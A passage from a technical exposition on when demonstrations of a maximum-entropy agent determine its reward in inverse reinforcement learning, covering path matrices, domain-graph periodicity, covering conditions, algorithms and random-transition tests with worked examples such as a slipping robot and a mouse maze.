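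The left-hand sides are equal, so Φ_1(dock) = Φ_1(field) and the model is weakly identifiable. It is also strongly identifiable, because all four values of d are equal. Kim and colleagues left open whether any models with random transitions are weakly identifiable, and this robot's model shows that some are.

Demonstrations can fail to determine the return of every trajectory even when the agent's actions affect where it is likely to end up. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, takes the left or the right road, and makes one more decision at its destination. The left road leads to the harbour with probability 0.9 and the right road with probability 0.1; otherwise, each leads to the market. Suppose we then add 10 to the reward for every action at the harbour, subtract 9 from the reward for taking the left road, and subtract 1 from the reward for taking the right road.

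| Road | Destination | Probability of destination | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | harbour | 0.9 | +1 |
| left | market | 0.1 | −9 |
| right | harbour | 0.1 | +9 |
| right | market | 0.9 | −1 |

The average change in return is zero on both roads, so the agent behaves as before, but the returns of the four outcomes have changed by different amounts. An observer who sees the agent favour the left road cannot tell whether the reward is for the road or the harbour. If each road always led to its own destination, this wouldn't matter for returns, since the agent would always receive the two rewards together. The slipping robot avoids this ambiguity because it can face the same choice at the dock on its last decision, when its destination no longer affects its return. Its behaviour then shows what the actions are worth apart from where they lead.

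### The uniformly random environment

In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is equally likely to be any of the states, whatever the agent does. The reward is c everywhere except in one special state, where it is c + 10 for every action. The agent can't make reaching the special state more likely, and all actions in a state give the same reward, so it does best to choose among them uniformly at random. It would do the same if the reward were c in every state.

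These two rewards are not trajectory equivalent, because each visit to the special state earns an extra 10 under one of them and nothing extra under the other. With two states, d is 10 in the special state and 0 in the ordinary one. If there are two decisions, γ = 1 and the agent starts in the ordinary state, then Φ_1 equals d and Φ_0 is 5 at the start. The single bracket is +5 if the agent moves to the special state and −5 if it does not, so d(τ) is 10 or 0 respectively.

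In this environment, an observer can learn how the actions in a state compare, but not how the states compare. Adding any function of the state to the reward would not change the demonstrations.

### A mistaken formula for trajectory probabilities

Kim and colleagues use the counterexample to correct what they call a common misconception in the literature on inverse reinforcement learning. With λ = 1, the mistaken formula says that, for random transitions,

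p_r(τ) = (1/Z) exp(r(τ)) P_0(s_0) Π_t P(s_(t+1)|s_t,a_t),

where P_0 is the distribution of starting states and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *X-MEN* (2022), for example, takes the exponential of the return as the demonstrator's probability of choosing a trajectory and multiplies it by the probability of the transitions. If this were right, the proof of Theorem 1 would carry over. The observer would divide out the known transition probabilities, take logarithms and read off the returns, and every model with random transitions would be weakly identifiable.

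In the two-state version of the counterexample, the formula gives the agent a probability of more than 0.9999 of landing in the special state, but the environment sends it there only half the time. No policy can produce the formula's distribution, because the formula treats the agent as choosing the whole trajectory, including the outcomes of random transitions.

The error can badly distort an estimated reward. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between a safe option with return 2 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, with no further choices. The gamble's expected return is 1, so a maximum-entropy agent takes it with probability e/(e + e²) ≈ 0.27. Under the mistaken formula, the agent would take the gamble more than 99 per cent of the time, because the factor e^10 for the jackpot makes its weight far larger than the others. Now suppose an observer knows the other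 two returns and fits the jackpot by maximum likelihood under this formula. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.83 instead of 10, because a larger jackpot would imply more wins than the observer sees.

The correct expression has one more term. For γ = 1, adding up the soft Bellman equations along a trajectory gives

p_r(τ) = P_0(s_0) Π_t P(s_(t+1)|s_t,a_t) × exp( (r(τ) − L(τ) − V_0(s_0)) / λ ),

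where L(τ) is the total luck on the way: the value of each state that the agent reached, minus the value it could expect when it acted. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an equivalent decomposition of the return to compare ways of fitting rewards. When the gamble pays 10, L is 10 − 1 = 9. When it pays nothing, L is −1. In both cases r(τ) − L(τ) = 1, the average worth of the gamble, and this is all that the agent's choice can reflect. With deterministic transitions L is always zero, and the simple formula is correct.

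Cao and colleagues interpret the mistaken formula differently. They compare it with the behaviour of a maximum-entropy agent and conclude that methods based on it tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(r(s,a)). Their conclusion makes sense for the infinite-horizon agent in their comparison, whose policy does not change over time, but it is too strong for a finite horizon. The robot with three decisions has deterministic transitions and follows the exponential formula exactly, yet it leaves the dock with probability 0.84, at an immediate loss, for the sake of later rewards. In a finite horizon, the formula misrepresents the agent's control over chance.

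### Causal entropy

The exponential formula comes from a method that Ziebart and co-workers proposed in 2008. Among the distributions over trajectories that match the averages observed in a set of demonstrations, the method picks the one with the highest entropy. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), Ziebart and co-workers meant it for deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, the highest-entropy distribution may not factor into a policy and the environment's transition probabilities, in which case no agent could produce it.

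One problem is that the entropy of a trajectory then includes the randomness of the environment, so an agent that maximised it would gain by going where outcomes are hardest to predict. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this gain "bonus entropy" and warns that it can lead to policies that simply seek out such places.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by building the order of events into the definition. The ordinary conditional probability of a sequence of actions, given a sequence of states, can let an early action depend on later states. In the gamble, this would let the agent's choice depend on whether the gamble was about to pay off. The causally conditioned probability uses only what the agent knows when it acts:

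P(a_0, …, a_(H−1) || s_0, …, s_(H−1)) = Π_t π_t(a_t|s_t).

The causal entropy is the expected value of the negative logarithm of this product. It measures the randomness of the agent's choices but not that of the environment. At γ = 1, it is the entropy term of the maximum-entropy agent defined here, and maximising it leads to the soft Bellman equations. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2010 model is identical to the 2008 one when transitions are deterministic. Both models are called "maximum entropy", which is probably one reason the simpler formula is also used where it does not hold.

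### Testing a model for weak identifiability

Shehab and colleagues give a test that works for any finite model, random or not. It uses the set K of all differences d that leave behaviour unchanged, which a computer can find by solving the linear equations for d and Φ above. It also uses a path matrix M for each starting state, with a row for each feasible trajectory from that state and a column for each state-action pair. The entries are discounted visit counts, so the product Md lists the values d(τ) for all these trajectories.

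Two rewards are trajectory equivalent if this list is constant for each starting state. A constant d gives a constant list, so the rewards are trajectory equivalent exactly when, for each starting state, d is a constant function plus a function that M maps to zero. The model is weakly identifiable if and only if every d in K has this form for every starting state.

In the two-state random environment with two decisions, K consists of all functions that depend on the state alone. One of them is 1 in the special state and 0 in the ordinary one. Its list contains a 1 for each trajectory that visits the special state and a 0 for every other trajectory, so the model fails. For the slipping robot, K contains only constant functions, so the model passes.

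The size of M is a problem because the number of trajectories usually grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab and colleagues' experiments use a 5 by 5 grid with four moves and a horizon of 15 decisions, and a move sometimes ends in an unintended cell. From any cell, each of the four moves can lead to at least three cells, so there are more than 10^15 trajectories.

They therefore propose a version that never stores the matrix. It takes a basis of K, a small set of functions that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. It then checks, one trajectory at a time, that each basis function has the same discounted sum on all of them. They state this for almost-strong identifiability, which requires the same constant for all starting states, and adapt it to weak identifiability by running it separately for each starting state. The procedure saves memory and can stop at the first mismatch,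 but it still has to check every trajectory to confirm that a model is weakly identifiable.

The condition on successors avoids this enumeration. Each basis function d determines its Φ on the reachable states, which we can compute by working back from the last decision. It is then enough to check that Φ_(t+1) is equal across the possible successors of each reachable state and action. For the 5 by 5 grid, this takes at most 14 × 25 × 4 = 1,400 comparisons of successors for each basis function.

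## When do returns determine the reward of every state and action?

In a weakly identifiable model, an observer with unlimited demonstrations knows the difference in return between any two trajectories from the same starting state. The observer can then look for the rewards of single state-action pairs by solving linear equations, without considering how the agent makes decisions. Since equal behaviour implies trajectory equivalence in such a model, the model is strongly identifiable exactly when trajectory equivalence implies state-action equivalence. Kim and colleagues state this as a proposition and then ask which environments allow enough different trajectories for the implication to hold.

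### Solving for the rewards

Take a model with one starting state. Multiplying its path matrix M, which holds the discounted visit counts, by the rewards gives the returns:

M r = returns.

In the two-room example, x and y both lead to the other room. With two decisions from A and γ = 1, the path matrix is:

| Trajectory | (A, x) | (A, y) | (B, x) | (B, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, x), (B, x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
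| (A, x), (B, y) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, y), (B, x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (A, y), (B, y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One of the four equations for the four unknowns is redundant. The first and last rows of M add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the middle two, so any three of the returns determine the fourth. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, which is 3 here. M maps the function (1, 1, −1, −1) to zero, and the alternative reward r̂ in the earlier example was r plus five times this function.

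Now keep the rooms and replace the actions by "stay" and "move". (Apart from the names, these are the transitions of the robot at its dock.) The matrix becomes:

| Trajectory | (A, stay) | (A, move) | (B, stay) | (B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| move, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| move, move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 4, and we can solve the system from the top down. If the four returns are 2, 1, 2 and 0, each plus the same unknown constant c, the rewards in column order are 1 + c/2, c/2, 2 + c/2 and c/2. As with the robot, the returns determine the rewards up to a constant shared by all the pairs.

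Kim and colleagues' Corollary 1 generalizes this. Suppose a model is weakly identifiable, has one starting state and γ = 1, and R contains every reward. Then the model is strongly identifiable if and only if the rank of M equals the number of state-action pairs.

The proof also works for γ below 1, as long as M contains discounted counts. It uses the same fact as the test for weak identifiability, that two rewards are trajectory equivalent exactly when d is a constant function plus a function that M maps to zero. If the rank equals the number of columns, M maps only the zero function to zero, so d is constant and the rewards are state-action equivalent. If the rank is lower, M maps some non-zero function n to zero. This n is not constant, because M maps a non-zero constant to a non-zero constant. So r and r + n have identical returns but are not state-action equivalent.

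The same algebraic problem arises in network tomography, where engineers infer a quantity for each link of a network from measurements along whole paths. Kim and colleagues point to work in that field on when path measurements determine the link values, and on algorithms that select linearly independent paths. Network paths have to start and end at designated measurement nodes, whereas trajectories in a Markov decision process start at the agent's starting state, all have H decisions and may pass through the same state-action pair many times.

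### The domain graph

The path matrix settles the question for only one horizon at a time, and its size usually grows exponentially with the horizon. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a property of the environment that doesn't involve the horizon.

The vertices of the domain graph are the state-action pairs, and an arrow leads from (s,a) to (s',a') if P(s'|s,a) is positive. This condition doesn't depend on a' because the agent can choose any action in s'. An initial pair is one whose state is a possible starting state. A feasible trajectory with H decisions is a walk along H − 1 arrows that begins at an initial pair.

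The k-th layer of a pair v is the set of pairs that the agent can reach from v in exactly k steps. These are the first layers in the two examples:

| Steps | From (A, x), when both actions change rooms | From (A, stay), when the agent can stay or move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both pairs in B | both pairs in A |
| 2 | both pairs in A | all four pairs |
| 3 | both pairs in B | all four pairs |

An initial pair covers the graph in T_0 steps if its layer T_0 contains every pair. The stay-or-move graph has T_0 = 2. In the other graph, the layers alternate between the rooms, so no layer contains all four pairs. Once a layer contains every pair, all later layers do too, because each pair can be reached from some pair in the layer before.

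A graph is strongly connected if a path leads from every vertex to every other. The period of a strongly connected graph is the greatest common divisor of the lengths of its cycles, and the graph is aperiodic if its period is 1. The first graph has period 2, because returning to a room always takes an even number of steps. The second has a cycle of length 1, from (A, stay) to itself, so it is aperiodic.

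### Covering is enough

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to proper models with strongly connected domain graphs. If such a model is weakly identifiable and some initial pair covers the graph in T_0 steps, then the model is strongly identifiable whenever T = H − 1 is at least 2T_0. Conversely, if such a model is strongly identifiable, then some initial pair covers the graph.

For the first half, let v be the initial pair that covers the graph, and let d be the difference between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. By weak identifiability, d has the same discounted sum along all trajectories that start at v. For any j ≥ T_0, the agent can get from v to every pair, including v itself, in exactly j steps. So if T − k ≥ T_0, the agent can return to v after exactly T − k steps and then follow any path from v for the remaining k steps.

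If two trajectories make the same round trip and then separate, the shared part contributes the same amount to both sums, so d must also have the same sum over the last k steps of each.

With k = 1, the trajectories differ only in their last pair, which can be any pair in the first layer of v. So d is constant on the first layer. With k = 2, the second-to-last pairs both lie in the first layer, where d is constant, so the last pairs must have equal d as well. These can be any two pairs in the second layer, so d is constant there too. The same step works for the third layer and onwards, up to k = T − T_0. If T ≥ 2T_0, this range includes k = T_0, and that layer contains every state-action pair. So d is constant everywhere. (The argument needs γ > 0, since otherwise nothing after the first decision counts.)

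In the stay-or-move example with five decisions, the round trip can be staying in A for the first three decisions. All the comparisons then come from the last two.

This half of the proof uses weak identifiability but not strong connection, and Kim and colleagues state it separately for graphs without strong connection. Covering alone is not enough when transitions are random. In the uniformly random environment, every state-action pair can lead to every other in a single step, so covering is easily satisfied, but the observer still cannot compare the states.

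### Periodic graphs

For the other half, suppose a strongly connected graph has period p greater than 1. Its vertices fall into p classes, and every arrow leads from one class to the next, with the last leading back to the first. All the actions in a state belong to the same class, because arrows lead to them from the same vertices. An agent that starts in class 0 is therefore in class 1 after one step, in class 2 after two, and so on, whatever it does.

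Adding 1 to every reward in class 0 increases the return of each trajectory that starts in that class by 1 + γ^p + γ^(2p) + …, up to the horizon. Trajectories that start in other classes also gain an amount that depends only on where they start. The old and new rewards are therefore trajectory equivalent, and in a proper model they lead to the same behaviour. But they are not state-action equivalent, so the model is not strongly identifiable at any horizon, again provided that R contains the altered reward. In their proof, Cao and colleagues similarly add c to the rewards of one class and subtract c/γ from those of the next, so that the two changes cancel as the agent passes through both classes.

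This proves the second half of the theorem if every graph that no initial pair covers has a period greater than 1. A strongly connected graph is aperiodic exactly when some initial pair covers it.

One direction is immediate. If the period is p > 1, each layer lies inside a single class, so no layer contains everything.

For the other direction, suppose the period is 1 and choose any initial pair v. Any number that divides the length of every round trip from v must also divide the length of every cycle in the graph, because the agent can travel to the cycle and back with or without going round it once. Since the period is 1, the only such number is 1. Joining two round trips makes another, so the set of round-trip lengths is closed under addition. Cao and colleagues prove that if no number above 1 divides every member of such a set, the set contains two numbers a and b with no common factor,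 and it contains every whole number from ab upwards. With round trips of 2 and 3 steps, for example, the agent can return after 4, 5, 6 or any larger number of steps. The agent can therefore make round trips until the time left equals the length of the shortest path to any chosen pair, then take that path and arrive at exactly time T_0. If T_0 is large enough, this works for all pairs at once.

A graph is primitive if, for some number m, a walk of exactly m steps leads from every vertex to every vertex. Van den Driessche notes the well-known result that a graph is primitive exactly when it is strongly connected and its cycle lengths have greatest common divisor 1.

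A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if it has even one self-loop, an arrow from a pair to itself, because a self-loop is a cycle of length 1. A pair has a self-loop when its action can leave the agent in the same state. Kim and colleagues consider a self-loop a mild requirement because they expect many physical environments to have a resting position, where the agent can apply no force and stay put. They list simulated physics, household navigation, mazes and some investment problems as domains with strongly connected graphs.

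### How long the demonstrations must be

*Periods of Connected Networks and Powers of Nonnegative Matrices* (Denardo, 1977) bounds the covering time. If a strongly connected graph has N vertices and period 1, a vertex on a cycle of length n can reach every vertex in exactly t steps for all t ≥ (N − 1)n. A pair with a self-loop therefore covers the graph in at most N − 1 steps. For the stay-or-move graph, this bound is 3 and the covering time is 2.

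Theorem 2 then requires T ≥ 4, or five decisions, although the path matrix already had full rank with two. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its proof uses at least T_0 steps on a round trip that contributes no information.

Cao and colleagues get shorter horizons by using the last decision. By the formula for potential shaping, d is the same for all actions in any state that the agent can occupy at that point. If the agent can be in any of the states then, we can write d as d(s). It is then enough to compare states, of which there are fewer than state-action pairs.

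Their Corollary 1 covers deterministic transitions with γ > 0 and one starting state s_0. In the simplest case, the agent can stay in s_0 and can reach every state from it in at most m transitions. The model is then strongly identifiable for every horizon H ≥ m + 1.

The proof is by induction on the distance from s_0. The agent can wait in s_0 and then take a shortest path that ends in any chosen state at the last decision, so d depends only on the state. If the agent waits the whole time, the sum is d(s_0) times 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1), and every other trajectory must have the same sum. If it waits and then moves to a state s one transition away for its last decision, only the last term can differ, so d(s) = d(s_0). A trajectory that ends in a state two transitions away passes through a state one transition away, where d equals d(s_0). Again only the last term can differ, so it too must equal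 d(s_0). Repeating the argument for larger distances covers every state.

In the stay-or-move example, m = 1, so two decisions suffice, which agrees with the rank calculation. A horizon shorter than m + 1 is never enough, because the agent would not act in the farthest state.

Cao and colleagues show that H ≥ m + RR' is also sufficient when the agent cannot stay in s_0 but has two round trips from it, of lengths R and R' with no common factor. The argument is simplest when γ = 1. Going round the first loop R' times takes as long as going round the second R times, so the agent can swap one for the other and continue as before. The swap must leave the sum of d unchanged, so the average of d per step is the same on both loops. The agent can now use these loops instead of waiting in s_0. Working outwards again, we can compare trajectories that go round for a while and then leave for different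 states, which shows that d equals this average everywhere.

They illustrate it with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it can only return to A, and from C it can only go to B. The agent can therefore return to A by a loop of length 2 (through B) or 3 (through C and B). Every state is at most one transition from A, so their bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

With two actions in every state, the covering time of this graph is 5. An agent that first goes to B is back in A after two steps, in B or C after three, in A or B after four, and can be anywhere after five. Theorem 2 therefore requires T ≥ 10, or at least 11 decisions. For γ = 1, the smallest horizon at which the path matrix has full rank is 5.

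| Example (γ = 1) | Kim and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Smallest H with full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or move | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Three states | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Four decisions are not enough in the three-state example because every possible sequence of states contains A exactly twice: A, B, A, B; A, B, A, C; and A, C, B, A. A bonus for being in A therefore raises every return equally. With five decisions, the agent can visit A three times (A, B, A, B, A) or only twice (A, C, B, A, C), so the bonus would affect its behaviour. If γ is below 1, four decisions are enough, because the second visit to A comes at different times in different sequences and is weighted accordingly.

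The gap between the columns matters when planning an experiment. A horizon below either bound may still identify the reward, and computing the rank of the path matrix shows whether it does. Full rank requires only as many linearly independent trajectories as there are state-action pairs, so one can stop adding rows once the rank reaches that number.

### When the agent cannot get back

Many environments are not strongly connected, since an agent can break something or walk through a one-way door, but covering is still sufficient for strong identifiability. Suppose an agent can wait at its starting state or go to D, and from D it alternates between D and E forever. It can never return to the start, but by choosing how long to wait it can be in any of the three states at the third step. Cao and colleagues' result, with m = 2, then gives strong identifiability from three decisions.

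Kim and colleagues point out that covering is no longer necessary for such graphs, and leave the exact condition open. An example with two starting states shows why. The agent starts in either F or G, each with positive probability. In both states it can wait or move to a third state, where it then remains. It can never travel between F and G, so no initial pair covers the graph. With two decisions, though, trajectories from F show that d is the same in F as in the third state, and trajectories from G show the same for G. All three values are therefore equal, and the model is strongly identifiable.

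With a single starting state, returns can determine the reward of every state and action only if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, whether or not the graph is strongly connected (Cao and colleagues' Theorem 3). In particular, the agent must be able to return to where it started. If it cannot, every trajectory visits the starting state exactly once, and adding a constant to all the rewards there changes every return by the same amount. Returns therefore cannot determine the rewards in tree-shaped processes, where the agent never revisits a state.

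### Two algorithms

Kim and colleagues offer two tests for a model that is already known to be weakly identifiable, such as a maximum-entropy model with deterministic transitions. The first is for strongly connected graphs:

1. Build the domain graph from the transition probabilities.
2. Compute the greatest common divisor of the lengths of its cycles.
3. Return "true" if this number is 1, and "false" otherwise.

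The answer is "true" if and only if the model is strongly identifiable at some horizon.

A graph can have a huge number of cycles, so the second step needs a method that doesn't list them. Kim and colleagues use the one by Denardo, whose work is proportional to the number of arrows. *An optimal algorithm for the period of a strongly connected digraph* (1993) does the same with a small modification of breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from one vertex. The search gives every vertex u a level ℓ(u), its distance from the first vertex. For each arrow from u to w, compute

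ℓ(u) + 1 − ℓ(w).

The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. The levels cancel around any cycle, so the numbers add up to the cycle's length, and any common divisor of the numbers divides every cycle length. Conversely, each number is the difference between the lengths of two round trips from the first vertex. One trip reaches w through u and the other reaches it directly, and both return from w by the same path. The period divides the lengths of both trips, so it divides each number.

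When x and y both change rooms, a search from (A, x) puts the pairs in B at level 1 and (A, y) at level 2. The arrows give only the numbers 0 and 2, so the period is 2 and the test returns "false". In the stay-or-move graph, the arrow from (A, stay) to itself gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the period is 1 whatever the other arrows give, and the test returns "true".

Both time and memory are proportional to the number of arrows. With deterministic transitions there are |S||A|² arrows, because each state-action pair leads to one state, where any action can follow. A grid with 10,000 cells and five actions has 250,000 arrows, which is trivial to process. For very large graphs, memory could matter more than time. *The complexity of computing the period and the exponent of a digraph* (Kiefer and Ryzhikov, 2024) shows that computing the period is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic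 machine can solve with working memory logarithmic in the size of the input.

The period is the wrong thing to compute when the graph is not strongly connected. Kiefer and Ryzhikov define it for such graphs as the least common multiple of the periods of the strongly connected parts that contain a cycle. By this definition, the example in which the agent waits and then alternates between D and E has period 2, although it is strongly identifiable. Kim and colleagues' second algorithm therefore tests for covering directly:

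1. Let |V| be the number of state-action pairs. Build a |V| by |V| matrix whose entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s',a') is P(s'|s,a).
2. Raise this matrix to the power |V|².
3. Return "true" if the rows for the initial pairs contain no zeros, and "false" otherwise.

An entry in the k-th power is positive exactly when k steps can lead from one pair to the other, so a row without zeros belongs to a pair that covers the graph. The definition of covering requires only one such row. The power |V|² is large enough because the covering time, if it exists, is at most |V|², and a pair that covers the graph after some number of steps also covers it after any larger number.

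Repeated squaring reaches this power in about 2 log₂|V| multiplications, so it takes time of order |V|³ log|V| and memory of order |V|². For the grid with 10,000 cells and five actions, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, so the second test needs far more time and memory than the first. High powers of small probabilities can also round to zero on a computer, so it is safer to replace each positive entry with 1 and record only whether a walk exists.

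If the second test returns "true", the model is strongly identifiable at every sufficiently long horizon. A "false" result is conclusive only when there is a single starting state (Cao and colleagues, Theorem 3). Neither test shows how long the demonstrations must be.

### Designing a maze

Kim and colleagues suggest how an experimenter might use these results. In their example, a neuroscientist studies male mice in a maze that contains cheese, the scent of females and traps, and wants to infer from the mice's movements how much each matters to them. Kim and colleagues recommend modeling the mouse as a maximum-entropy agent and building the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

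Suppose the maze is a square grid coloured like a chessboard, and the mouse has to step to a neighbouring cell at every decision. Each step takes the mouse to a cell of the other colour, so the domain graph has period 2. Adding 10 to the reward of every action on a black cell would not change the mouse's behaviour. So if the cheese is on a black cell and the trap on a white one, no number of recordings can show how the rewards at the two cells compare.

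Letting the mouse rest in one cell removes the problem. On a 5 by 5 grid where it can rest in its starting corner, the farthest cell is eight steps away, and trials of nine decisions are enough. The recording has to count each rest as a decision, because if it leaves out the pauses, the cells again alternate in colour as on a chessboard and the problem returns.

The mouse must also be able to reach the resting place and return from it. This matters if a trial ends when the mouse leaves the maze. The end state that keeps all trajectories the same length has a self-loop, but the mouse can't return from it, so the graph is not strongly connected and the rule that one self-loop is enough doesn't apply.

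Suppose a maze has two cells, A and B, and in either cell a mouse can cross to the other or leave for good. The mouse starts in A and has four decisions, with γ = 1. Now suppose we add 1 to the reward for crossing from A to B and subtract 1 from the reward for either action in B. Whenever the mouse crosses to B it gains 1, and it loses 1 at its next decision. The fourth decision never adds an unmatched gain, because a mouse still in the maze by then is in B. No return changes, so the returns do not determine the rewards even up to a constant, although the mouse can still be moving back and forth between the cells when the trial ends. If the mouse can also rest in A, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant from trials of only two decisions.

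## How can strong identifiability be tested when transitions are random?

The tests in the previous section assume weak identifiability, which random transitions do not guarantee. Without it, the path matrix can give the wrong answer.

Take the uniformly random environment with an ordinary state O, a special state S and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts in O and makes two decisions, with γ = 1. These are four of its eight trajectories:

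| Trajectory | (O, 1) | (O, 2) | (S, 1) | (S, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (O, 1), (O, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (O, 1), (O, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (O, 1), (S, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (O, 1), (S, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix has rank 4, so if we knew the returns, we could determine the rewards up to a constant. But we can't infer the returns from demonstrations in this environment. Whatever the agent does, it makes an average of 1.5 decisions in O and 0.5 in S.

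### Counting expected visits

Behaviour still determines differences in expected return. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. We can therefore replace the path matrix with a matrix N, where each row lists one policy's expected discounted visit counts. We only need rows for policies that fix one action for every state and time, because the expected visit counts of any other policy are a weighted average of theirs.

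For a maximum-entropy agent with one starting state, and with R containing every reward, the model is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank of N equals the number of state-action pairs. A reward difference d leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which means that all entries of Nd are equal. The rest of the proof is the same as for the path matrix. With deterministic transitions, each row of N describes a single trajectory, so N and the path matrix have the same rows.

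In the uniformly random environment, N maps the function that is 1 in O and −3 in S to zero, because 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. N has rank 3, and the model correctly fails the test.

N is usually far too large to write down. A 5 by 5 grid with four actions and 15 decisions has 4^375 policies of this kind. Work by Cao and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues leads to smaller calculations.

### Full access and full action-rank

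Cao and colleagues use two conditions, both for a single starting state s_0. A model has full access at horizon H if the agent can be in any state when it makes its last decision, after H − 1 transitions. It has full action-rank if the expected visits to states vary enough with the agent's actions. More precisely, the matrix with one row for each sequence of actions, listing the expected discounted number of visits to each state, must have rank equal to the number of states.

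Their Theorem 4 shows that a maximum-entropy model with both properties is strongly identifiable. The proof by Cao and colleagues begins at the last decision, where nothing follows:

r(s,a) = λ log π_(H−1)(a|s) + V_(H−1)(s).

With full access, the observer knows this last policy in every state. The only unknowns are the values V_(H−1)(s), one for each state, which we write as v(s).

Substituting this expression for r into the soft Bellman equation at an earlier time gives

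V_t(s) = v(s) + λ log( π_(H−1)(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_(t+1)(s').

This holds for every action a, so we can start at s_0 and apply it repeatedly along any sequence of actions. The result is

V_0(s_0) = Σ_s m(s) v(s) + a known number,

where m(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under that sequence. Each sequence supplies one such equation. If the lists m have full rank, the equations determine v for any given value of V_0(s_0). Raising V_0(s_0) by c raises every v(s) by c/(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)), and this is the usual undetectable constant.

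The robot whose wheels slip one time in ten satisfies both conditions with two decisions and γ = 1. If it first stays, it makes 2 visits to the dock and none to the field. If it first goes, it averages 1.1 visits to the dock and 0.9 to the field. The lists (2, 0) and (1.1, 0.9) are linearly independent, which agrees with the earlier finding that the model is strongly identifiable.

Suppose the door between the two rooms A and B sticks. Whichever action the agent takes, it changes rooms with probability 0.9 and stays put otherwise. Every state-action pair now has a self-loop, and any pair covers the domain graph in one step. But an agent starting from A averages 1.1 visits to A and 0.9 to B whatever it does, so the rank is 1 and the observer still can't compare the rooms. The rule that one self-loop is enough can therefore fail when transitions are random, because the agent's choices must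 also affect how often it is in each state.

### Plans that react to chance

The converse of Theorem 4 is that a model with full access but without full action-rank is not strongly identifiable. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a sequence of actions.

Suppose an agent starts in A and can stay or leave. Leaving A takes it to B or C with equal probability. Leaving B takes it to C, and leaving C takes it to B. It makes three decisions with γ = 1, and the last one doesn't affect its visits.

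| First two decisions | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| stay, leave | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| leave, then stay or leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| leave, then stay if in B and leave if in C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows cover all plans that fix the actions in advance. They have rank 2 because B and C always receive equal numbers of visits. The last plan lets the agent react to where it lands, and adding it raises the rank to 3.

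This model is strongly identifiable. The agent can be in any of the three states at its last decision, so d depends only on the state. An agent in B with two decisions left can make the last one in B or in C, so its behaviour reveals any difference between d(B) and d(C). Then the choice between staying in A and leaving it fixes d(A) as well.

If the definition is read literally, with fixed sequences, an identifiable model would therefore fail the test. In a footnote, Cao and colleagues allow the set of actions to be replaced by the set of maps from states to actions. The matrix then includes the last row, and the converse holds. The other half of the theorem holds on either reading.

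### Enough independent actions

Corollary 2 in Cao and colleagues' paper gives a condition to check in each state. If, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states, then the sufficient conditions from the deterministic case also apply to random transitions, with the same bounds on the horizon.

At the dock, staying gives the probabilities (1, 0) of being at the dock or in the field next, and going gives (0.1, 0.9). Subtracting 0.11 times the first list from 1.11 times the second gives (0, 1), which is certain arrival in the field. We can combine the linear equations with these weights even though no policy can take an action with a negative probability. The combined equations are the same as those for a robot that never slips. Since the robot can stay at the dock and reach the field in one transition, two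 decisions are enough.

Cao and colleagues present the corollary as an answer to a concern that the economists Magnac and Thesmar raised in 2002. The corollary shows that in a sufficiently rich decision problem, a finite horizon and a reward that doesn't change over time are enough to identify the reward. The condition is demanding because even a small chance of landing in an additional state raises the number of actions needed. The model of the agent with states A, B and C is strongly identifiable but doesn't satisfy the condition, since A has two actions and three possible next states.

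### Where the agent can be after its last decision

Some models can be ruled out without computing a rank. A model is not strongly identifiable if it has a state that the agent cannot be in immediately after its last decision, whatever state it starts from.

To prove this, use potential shaping with Φ_t equal to 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, for every t < H. This gives

d(s,a) = 1 − γ P(x|s,a) if s = x, and d(s,a) = −γ P(x|s,a) otherwise.

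At every decision before the last, d has the required form by construction. At the last decision, Φ_H must be zero, so the formula requires d(s,a) = Φ_(H−1)(s), without the term γ P(x|s,a). The agent cannot reach x with its last decision, so this term is zero for every action in every state the agent can occupy at that point. Therefore d has the required form there too, and it leaves behaviour unchanged.

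We still have to check that d isn't constant. Since d is never negative at x and never positive elsewhere, it could be constant only if it were zero everywhere. That would require that γ = 1, that the agent never leaves x, and that it can't enter x from any other state. The agent can't be in x after its last decision, so in this case it can't start there either and never visits x. We can then change the rewards at x freely.

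In the original two rooms, an agent that starts in A is back in A after two decisions, so it cannot be in B. Taking x = B and γ = 1 gives d = 1 for both actions in B and d = −1 for both in A. This is the undetectable change found earlier, with the sign reversed.

Reachability after the last decision is necessary but not sufficient. The rooms with the sticking door satisfy it, as does the uniformly random environment.

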